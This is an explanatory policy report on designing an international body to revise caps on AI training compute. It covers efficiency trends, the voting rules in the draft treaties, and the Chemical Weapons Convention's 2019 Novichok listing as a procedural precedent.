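# Who Would Sit on an International Body That Revises AI Training-Compute Caps, and How It Would Vote

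## What a compute-threshold review body would decide

Several draft international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Training methods improve every year, so the same limit would allow more capable models over time, and someone must be able to revise it. No international body does this today. The available evidence on who should sit on such a body, and how they should vote, comes from the drafts and from organisations that revise technical limits or judge technical evidence in other fields: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer.

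### Training compute and caps

During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model handles its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in operations per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. Because the totals are so large, specialists write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

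*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to calculate the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the duration of the training, and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 20% to 60%. The second, which needs no hardware records, multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six, because each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

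A compute cap is a level of training compute above which training is prohibited. "Threshold" is a broader term that includes levels that only trigger reporting or monitoring. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers must meet extra evaluation, reporting and security requirements, but it has no cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has drafted an agreement with both. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires declaration, prior approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. A training run at that cap would cost around a million dollars and use about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese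 model DeepSeek-R1.

Caps apply to training compute because developers can estimate it before they start and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. Capping capabilities would be more direct, but MIRI explains that nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. However, compute tracks capability only roughly, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

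### How fast a fixed cap loosens

An algorithmic efficiency gain is an improvement in methods that lets the same training compute produce a more capable model. The term covers new model designs and better training data, and the data may account for more of the gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how far better methods raise capability when training compute is fixed. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and related capability *C* to training compute *F* by the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is the effect of extra compute on capability and *b* is the quality of the methods. A cap limits *F*, but *b* can keep rising. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.3 units a year, while total capability rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under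 a fixed cap, capability would thus have kept rising at a little over half its usual pace.

The same equation gives the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. With *k* at 0.168, that factor is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The estimates range widely, from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is based on only three families of Llama models.

A reasonable working figure is a gain of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. It comes from Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, a review of the evidence from February 2026 by Anson Ho, the lead author of the benchmark study. It is a best guess, and Ho concedes that it might change with the day and with what was for breakfast. Its merit is that it takes in all training compute, including the later stages of training that most older estimates leave out. For a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP,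 it has these consequences:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed for a given capability halves every | Cap that holds capability constant after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 12 months | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10× (working figure) | 3.6 months | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| 50× (high end) | 2.1 months | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Under the working estimate, the cap would have to fall within two years to 10²² FLOP, the monitoring threshold MIRI proposes, which it chose so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Under the low estimate, the body could keep up by meeting once a year and halving the cap each time.

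Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× a year, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what others count. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. That is close to what matters for a cap below the frontier, since models under such a cap would at first be catching up with ones that already exist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5× a year, though mainly for the compute needed to run models. Sparse data also make the estimates less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on around a fifth of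 the training compute, and Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from that pair would give a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million, per year.

Past rates of algorithmic progress also might not continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) uses an extrapolation to attribute 88% of the measured gains to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. These are the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. If this is right, a cap that stops runs from growing would itself slow the gains. However, the experiments used far smaller runs than the ones at issue, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. MIRI's draft would also restrict the research that produces the gains, which would help slow them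 to the extent that anyone could enforce it.

Other evidence points to faster gains. Over 11 weeks in 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed its staff. They estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.1× to 2.9×. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The working figure predates this finding, so if it is wrong for today, it may well be too low.

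### Measuring, recommending and deciding

Revising a cap involves measuring what a given amount of training compute now yields, recommending a number based on that measurement, and making a binding decision on the cap. The same people need not do all three.

Measuring is the most technical of the three, and the main obstacle is access to data. To estimate the rate of gain, analysts need each model's training compute, capabilities and date, but companies often keep training compute secret. Even invited outsiders face limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A review body with no right to such data would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose. It could run its own experiments, training models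 with and without an innovation, but Erben and colleagues describe these as prohibitively expensive and ask whether public authorities could fund them.

Statistical monitoring is cheaper but gives false alarms. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. Even deciding how many false alarms to accept requires weighing the harm they would do against the harm of missing a real acceleration.

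The measurers also need rules on what compute to count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Whether to count the teacher's compute is a matter of convention, and so is whether to count the compute another model used to generate training data. Erben and colleagues would generally leave the latter out, but a recital of the AI Act includes it.

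Even if the body knew exactly what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce this year, it would still have to decide whether such a model is too dangerous to permit, and how sure it wants to be, before recommending a cap. MIRI describes the choice as between leaving a great deal of value unused and running a catastrophic risk, and admits that nobody knows how high a cap is too high. It advises braking hard, as a driver would in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. That is a defensible attitude to risk, but someone else could accept every fact in the argument and choose to proceed slowly instead.

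The level of the cap also depends on its purpose. A government that worries mainly about superintelligence could tolerate models somewhat better than today's, but one that worries about jobs might want no improvement at all, which MIRI notes would require a lower cap.

Two recommendations that share much of their reasoning show how far such judgements can move a threshold. MIRI takes its list of reasons for using compute from Erben and colleagues, and both accept that efficiency gains push a threshold downward over time. MIRI recommends 10²⁴ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the present one would cover too many models for regulators to examine properly. They add that society may learn to live with a capability that once looked dangerous, which is another reason to raise the threshold. The hundredfold gap reflects different purposes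 rather than a disagreement about measurement, since MIRI's number is for a ban and the other is for choosing which models to inspect. Erben and colleagues say that questions such as when to update a threshold are hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective".

In setting a cap, the body would also decide who bears the burden. A low cap most burdens the companies and countries that would otherwise build larger models, and the people who would have used them. A cap that is too high may harm people even in countries that train no models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how lowering the cap also makes monitoring more intrusive for every state. As dangerous models need less compute, developers can train them on smaller groups of chips, so inspectors must look into smaller facilities. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, controlling AI through compute would probably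 stop working.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, says a cap "must be lowered" once catastrophically dangerous models can be trained below it. That is hard to dispute, but members of a review body would argue about which models count as catastrophically dangerous and how likely a catastrophe must be. They could not safely wait for proof, because lowering the cap after a developer has trained such a model would not remove it, and other states may have no way to verify that every copy is gone.

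### Members, votes and three tests

Three kinds of member could do this work. Instructed delegates speak and vote as their governments direct. Experts serving in a personal capacity are chosen for their knowledge and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. The secretariat is an organisation's permanent international staff, led by a director-general, and is well suited to the routine part of the measuring.

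The voting rules fall into a few types. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects, so one objector can block it. A qualified majority requires a set share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds. A double majority requires a proposal to win in each of two groups, or by each of two measures. Weighted voting bases each member's number of votes on a measure such as the money it pays in or the compute it owns. Under a silence procedure, a proposal takes effect unless a member, or a set number of members, objects by a deadline.

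Any combination of members and voting rule has to pass three tests. The members must be able to judge the evidence (expertise). Those bound by a decision must accept it, including those who voted against it (legitimacy). The body must also be likely to adopt a needed change, whether it lowers or raises the cap (low deadlock risk).

It is hard for a review body to be expert, independent of industry and accountable to governments all at once. Many of the people who best understand efficiency gains work for the companies that a cap would restrain. Excluding them would deprive the body of their knowledge, but if they have seats, people may suspect that the industry is writing its own limit. Independent scientists would raise less suspicion, but a government may well object to letting people it cannot instruct decide how much risk its citizens run or how much income its companies give up.

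Delegates who vote on their governments' instructions can answer for those choices at home, but they also bring their governments' disputes into the body's decisions. Consensus is the rule that best reassures each government, but it gives every one of them a veto. Majority voting removes the veto but disadvantages outvoted states, and an outvoted state with many chips can do real damage by refusing to admit inspectors.

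Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2× to 50× a year, so conscientious experts have good reason to ask for more data before they name a number. But at the working figure, every six months of further study effectively loosens the cap by a factor of about three.

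## Who may change the cap in the draft AI treaties

People who propose international limits on AI training have written a lot about the limits and how to verify them, but much less about how to change them. Two drafts are exceptions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, followed in November with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two drafts have much of their wording in common and both set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they put different governments in charge of changing it.

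| Clause | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| States outside the council | One vote each in a yearly conference, which elects the ten | May send recommendations, and may join debates by invitation |
| Vote on a new cap | Consensus for 24 hours, then a simple majority | Either member can veto |
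| Emergency change | Director-General alone, for thirty days | Director-General alone, for thirty days |
| Choice of Director-General | Two thirds of the council | Both members must agree |
| Change to the voting rules | Amendment that no party opposes | Amendment agreed by the council alone |
| Notice before withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

### The council of fifteen

Under the book draft, a change to the cap begins in the secretariat. Its staff may test models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of training compute now yields. The Director-General then proposes a new cap to the Executive Council, whose members seek consensus. If they have not reached it after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The draft bases its structure of conference, council and secretariat on the OPCW, and the council's decision-making on that of the IAEA's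 Board of Governors.

The five permanent members always have seats but, unlike in the Security Council, they have no veto. If all 15 members vote, a new cap needs eight votes, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. The quorum is ten, and at a meeting of that size, six votes could change the cap for every state in the treaty.

Some smaller decisions need more votes than raising the cap for everyone, which takes eight. The council needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to exempt an activity from the cap, such as training models for medical use. This is probably an oversight, and negotiators could fix it by requiring a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it.

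Moving the cap to another part of the treaty would also change who decides. The drafters put their numbers in the main text to make the proposal concrete, and expect that a real treaty might keep such details elsewhere. If the cap were moved to an annex, an obvious place for it, only the conference of all member states could revise it, on the council's recommendation. The conference normally meets once a year, so a procedure designed to take a day or two could take months.

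The founders would also find it hard to change the voting rules they chose. Under Article XIV of the book draft, changing those rules requires an amendment. A third of the parties must support an amendment before the others will consider it, and a single negative vote defeats it. Even when the council recommends an amendment to all parties, any one of them can stop it by objecting within 90 days.

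The parties would meet every three years to review the whole treaty. Under the working assumption that efficiency improves tenfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of a thousand between reviews, so the council would have to make nearly all the revisions to the cap.

### The council of two

Scher and colleagues' draft has no conference. The United States and China form the Executive Council, pay the whole budget, and jointly control the secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body. The secretariat may change the cap, but either government can veto the change. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two countries.

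The two governments can also rewrite any article of the agreement, including the ones on governance, if both agree. They must send the other parties an explanation but do not need their consent.

Another clause lets the United States or China tighten the rules alone. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either government could in effect lower the cap to 10²² FLOP by refusing every request, but neither could raise it without the other. The book draft is more lenient, because developers may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer.

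The council is small mainly because the United States and China lead in AI. No agreement would work without them, and Scher and colleagues expect both to have an outsized say whatever the treaty provides. The drafters also want changes to be quick, which is easier when fewer governments have to agree. Finally, they want each side to rely on its own inspectors and intelligence services, so that it gives up as little autonomy as possible.

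The book draft had already mentioned a treaty between these two countries as an alternative. It acknowledges that governments might not want to give an international agency so much authority, or might doubt that the agency could stay independent of its most powerful members.

Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the council. They expect that states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, may negotiate for a seat. Under the draft's rules, each new member would also have a veto, so adding members would make the council more representative but slower.

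### What each council gains and loses

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. The rule does prevent either government from raising the cap alone. But as algorithms improve, a fixed cap allows more capable models, so a government that wants them only has to veto reductions. The rule therefore protects much better against a hasty increase in the cap than against a failure to lower it.

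No single member can block a council of fifteen, so a needed reduction is more likely to pass, but it might be harder to carry out. The council could outvote the United States and China together, and would then depend on both to apply a limit they had opposed. Either could give notice to withdraw, but would have to spend the following 12 months handing over its large chip clusters or disabling them under supervision. A great power that had just lost a vote on what it saw as a matter of national security might well refuse to do either.

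The book draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Few governments would want to use these against a nuclear power over a disputed cap. The majority rule would probably work best when the United States and China agreed but smaller states disagreed, or when neither the United States nor China cared much about the result.

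The council of two is bad for all other countries. Their companies would have to obey the cap and their data centres would have to admit inspectors, but their governments could not vote on either. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence, the promise of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. Those means might well get states to sign, but willing cooperation is harder to obtain, and the agreement needs it from a few places in particular. MIRI points out that most AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

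The Netherlands could win an elected seat on the fifteen-member council. Taiwan could not easily win one because, under both drafts, it would accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), instead of joining as a party.

Neither council has seats for independent scientists. Both drafts leave the technical work to the secretariat and the final decision to governments, so it matters what evidence the members can see. In the book draft, the agency may give governments a summary of its test results, and a small country on the council might have little other evidence. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China, which could have their own experts check its conclusions. All members of a wider council would need the same kind of access,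 or at least advisers they all trusted.

### The Director-General's thirty days

Both drafts let the Director-General change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Sudden discoveries are a better reason for such a power than gradual progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold per year, it falls by only about 17% in thirty days. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it falls by about 9%. But they also cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, and they warn that a similar advance could come with little notice. A Director-General who learned of such an advance could lower the cap the same day, before developers had time to use it.

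The power also covers the size above which inspectors monitor chip clusters, which has to change with the cap. Both drafts exempt clusters with no more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If the cap fell to 10²³ FLOP and the cluster limit stayed the same, an unmonitored cluster could reach the cap in about ten weeks.

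Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but they also provide that an emergency change stays in effect for thirty days. It is unclear from the text whether a government could veto such a change on the first day. If it could, the emergency power would be of little use when the United States and China disagreed.

The clause also allows increases to the cap, not only reductions. A Director-General could conceivably raise the cap by arguing that states outside the agreement were pulling ahead and that waiting was more dangerous than raising it. Limiting the power to reductions would be simple.

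The book draft concedes that world leaders may hesitate to give technical staff this much authority. It also says technical experts are likely to doubt that diplomats can settle difficult technical questions or keep up with the field. It suggests a possible compromise: a separate procedure for each definition, depending on how much is at stake and how quickly technology might make the definition outdated. For example, the secretariat could decide alone how to count FLOP in a new chip format, while the council kept control of the cap. This seems better than a single procedure for everything, but changes in counting rules can also loosen a cap, so governments would want a way to challenge them.

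### Drafts that leave the vote open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also proposes banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

The text lets the parties review the cap and discuss changes, but it has no rule for adopting them. A government that opposed a reduction could therefore argue that a meeting of the parties had no power to impose it, and the others would find little in the text to rebut that argument.

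The parties would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over adjusting the cap. Those negotiations would have to settle who sat on the agency and how they voted. The agency would also research powerful AI systems, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. This is a serious conflict of interest, because the agency would be judging whether its own work was safe enough to continue.

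In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) would leave the compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They consider the institutes "best placed to specify and revise" the threshold and to decide how to calculate it. The threshold would trigger audits, but member states would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found its risks unacceptable.

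The institutes already employ people who test models, who could also measure progress and choose the threshold. But the institutes may not represent every country the treaty needs. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China in the treaty, but at the time of their review China had no official national institute, only five institutions that between them did similar work. Their recommendations also include no way to settle disagreements between institutes, which could easily arise over a threshold that affected some countries' companies more than others'.

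National laws avoid this problem by naming one authority. As Scholefield and colleagues describe, the EU's AI Act gives the task of revising its threshold to the EU AI Office, and a 2023 US executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. A California bill that the governor vetoed would have given it to a state agency. A single office can revise the threshold every few months if necessary because a government can overrule it, but no such authority exists between states. In the treaty drafts, the nearest equivalent to a single office's power is the Director-General's emergency power.

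*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on the same institutes. As they test models together and agree on methods, their network could grow into an International AI Agency that sets safety standards, inspects data centres and spreads the benefits of AI. Governments would work out risk thresholds at the regular AI summits, and the agency could later turn them into common standards. The advantage of this path is that it starts with existing bodies, but Belfield expects it to take years or decades.

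The agency's thresholds would also serve a different purpose from a cap. Belfield discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, which should rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems, whereas a cap would have to fall. Belfield would have the agency both promote AI and guard against its dangers, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Staff with that mandate might find it hard to recommend tighter limits year after year.

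### Raising the cap

Most of these proposals treat a strict cap as temporary, so they also need rules for when governments want to raise it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how governments might do this. The paper reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a single state wants to leave.

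Finke recommends that the parties create a new organisation when the agreement begins. After a fixed period, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing more powerful AI safely. Its members would have time to study the problem before having to commit themselves. An expiry date would be easier to verify, but companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the years before then preparing to rush ahead.

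The parties could instead require a council of experts to approve any increase. Finke writes that governments might reject the council's judgement because they weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment and less about AI systems escaping human control, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. A government that foresaw such a conflict might decline to join the treaty.

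Finke suggests giving the experts a narrower task. They would judge only whether someone had solved problems on a list of specific research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This could work well for raising a cap, because the parties can wait for a clear answer. It would help less with lowering one, because developers could train more capable models during the wait.

Finke would also let a state leave after four months' notice, because a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. The two detailed drafts require twelve months. Shorter notice might persuade more governments to accept majority decisions, since they could leave sooner if they found one intolerable. It would also make threats to leave more credible, which would give large states more influence over the vote.

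### How far apart the proposed caps are

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set a strict cap. Scher and colleagues set the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the highest cap, 10²⁷, and would also require licences above 10²⁵. In 2023, Miotti had supported a cap of 10²⁴, a thousandth of the one he later proposed in *A Narrow Path*.

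At the working figure, efficiency improves a thousandfold in three years. An unrevised cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow roughly what a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows today. The procedure for changing the cap would therefore matter for longer than the starting number, even if negotiators spent months arguing over the number and neglected the procedure.

Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s' worth of chips if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size. Before voting to lower a cap, members of a review body would need to know what inspectors could realistically find, as well as what a training run could produce.

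### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have not come close to agreeing on a cap or on a body to revise one. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was among those who proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. On November 23, 2026, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*), which leaves little time to settle membership and voting.

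Talks on common thresholds have moved slowly. According to Belfield, governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul planned to identify the levels at which risks from advanced models would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, still sets no common risk limits. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China.

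Scher and colleagues, whose agreement depends on those two governments, expect other steps to come before a cap. They suggest that the governments first issue a joint declaration on responsible use of AI, then set up secure lines of communication and give advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiate binding limits. They see a precedent in a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

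## Which changes can be made without a new treaty: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The founders of a review body must decide what it may change by itself. States normally ratify a treaty through their own institutions, often a parliament, before it binds them. If they also had to ratify every new compute cap, the caps would lag years behind training methods. But few governments would join a treaty whose terms a committee could rewrite at will.

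The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) separates amendments, which states must ratify, from technical changes, which they need not. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. In 2019 its members used the procedure for technical changes to add a group of nerve agents to the convention's lists, while several of them were accusing Russia of attempted murder with one of those agents.

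### Amendments and technical changes

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may propose an amendment, but only a special Amendment Conference can consider it. That conference meets only if a third of the members, currently 65, support further consideration within 30 days. To pass, the amendment needs votes from a majority of all members, currently 97, and no votes against. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so a state can also block an amendment by voting for it and never ratifying. Once in effect, the amendment binds all members, including those that abstained.

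Technical changes apply to the annexes, and follow an easier route:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all members and has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
3. The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days.
4. If any member objects, the Conference of all members decides at its next session.
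5. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

An objection thus only delays a technical change, whereas under the book draft of an AI treaty an objection can defeat an amendment.

The CWC lets members change most annex provisions by this easier route only if the change is administrative or technical. For the Annex on Chemicals, which holds the lists, members use the easier route whatever the change is. Some other annex provisions can be changed only by amendment, including parts of the confidentiality rules and the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand on another's territory. Governments presumably wanted to be sure that nobody could change those without their consent.

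### The 2019 change to the lists

The convention lists chemicals in schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with few or no uses except as weapons, and has the strictest rules on declaration and inspection. It originally left out the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to list them, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon.

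On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical. In nearby Amesbury in late June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. She died in early July.

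Governments began to discuss changing the schedules within weeks of the first poisoning. In April 2018 Guatemala asked the secretariat whether the case might call for a change under Article XV, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one. But Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, writes that those asking for a draft did not fully realize that a member state had to make a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so six months later. A compute review body could avoid this delay by letting its secretariat propose a new cap, as the book draft does.

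The joint proposal covered two whole families of molecules. Each molecule had four parts that could vary, which by Kelle's count allowed about 300 billion structures, not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic, and that two families might still be too few. In November 2018 it submitted its own package of five groups. The first two contained only seven molecules, all from the families in the joint proposal, and the third was one more Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched but never made into weapons. The fifth consisted of compounds that some publications had called Novichoks.

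The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council voted down Russia's package, largely because the secretariat had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, according to the CWC CSP-24 Report's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a bulletin by Richard Guthrie for a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

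Russia asked the three sponsors to merge the proposals, but they refused, and in September Russia dropped the fifth group. The Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus with a single fall of the gavel, and the delegates applauded, according to Guthrie's *Conclusion of the general debate* (2019).

The date of Russia's objection comes from Guthrie's first bulletin. The other dates below appear in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which is the Conference's decision on the joint proposal, and in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019):

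| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury | – |
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the joint proposal | 226 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General evaluates it | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends it | 31 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 85 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts it | 232 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 13 |
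| 7 June 2020 | Change takes effect | 180 |

The change took 600 days from proposal to effect. If AI training became ten times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 44 in that time. A cap that was right when proposed would therefore be far too high when it took effect.

Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect about eight months earlier. It would still have taken about a year, because of the 90-day objection period and the 180 days before entry into force. A treaty on compute could shorten both periods to a few weeks. It could also require the Conference to meet soon after an objection, online if necessary, since most of the delay in 2019 came from waiting for the yearly session. Members could also base the new cap on the efficiency gains they expect by the date it takes effect, but they would then have to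 agree on a forecast.

### Why Russia agreed

Russia could delay the joint proposal but probably could not have stopped it, because when the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The same week, members voted on a budget that included money for investigators to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and China opposed the budget, but it passed by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). Russia had good reason to expect a similar defeat if it forced a vote on the schedules.

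Russia could also claim a success. Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its alternative proposal. The final list may have been easier for Russia to accept because it included carbamates from American research as well as the Novichoks from the Soviet programme.

The secretariat's evaluation helped settle the dispute over the fifth group. Costanzi and Koblentz think Russia dropped the group partly because the evaluation had left Russia with little hope of winning over other members. The convention already contained the criteria for Schedule 1, so the secretariat only had to compare the chemicals with them. Governments would need to write similar criteria for a compute cap, such as the capabilities that a permitted training run must not produce. Without such criteria, the staff could report how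 fast training was improving but could not tell members whether a proposed cap met the treaty's standard.

Finally, the change put very little burden on Russia. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and the new agents had no known commercial uses. States also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where Soviet scientists reportedly first developed Novichoks.

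In the CWC CSP-24 Report's *The closing day of the CSP and some reflections* (2019), Guthrie argues that consensus is impossible when a member is breaking the treaty, because that member will never agree to measures against it. The schedule change is a partial exception because it did not require Russia to admit anything, and the Conference's decision mentions the incident in Salisbury but blames nobody. A lower compute cap would be much harder to agree on in this way, since it would make planned training runs illegal and some companies would lose money from the day it took effect.

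### The Scientific Advisory Board

The OPCW gets outside scientific advice from its Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General appoints the board's 25 members from candidates that governments nominate. According to the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General consults governments on the choice and must aim for a fair regional balance and a wide range of expertise. Members may come from universities, chemical companies or military organisations. They serve three-year terms, with at most two in a row.

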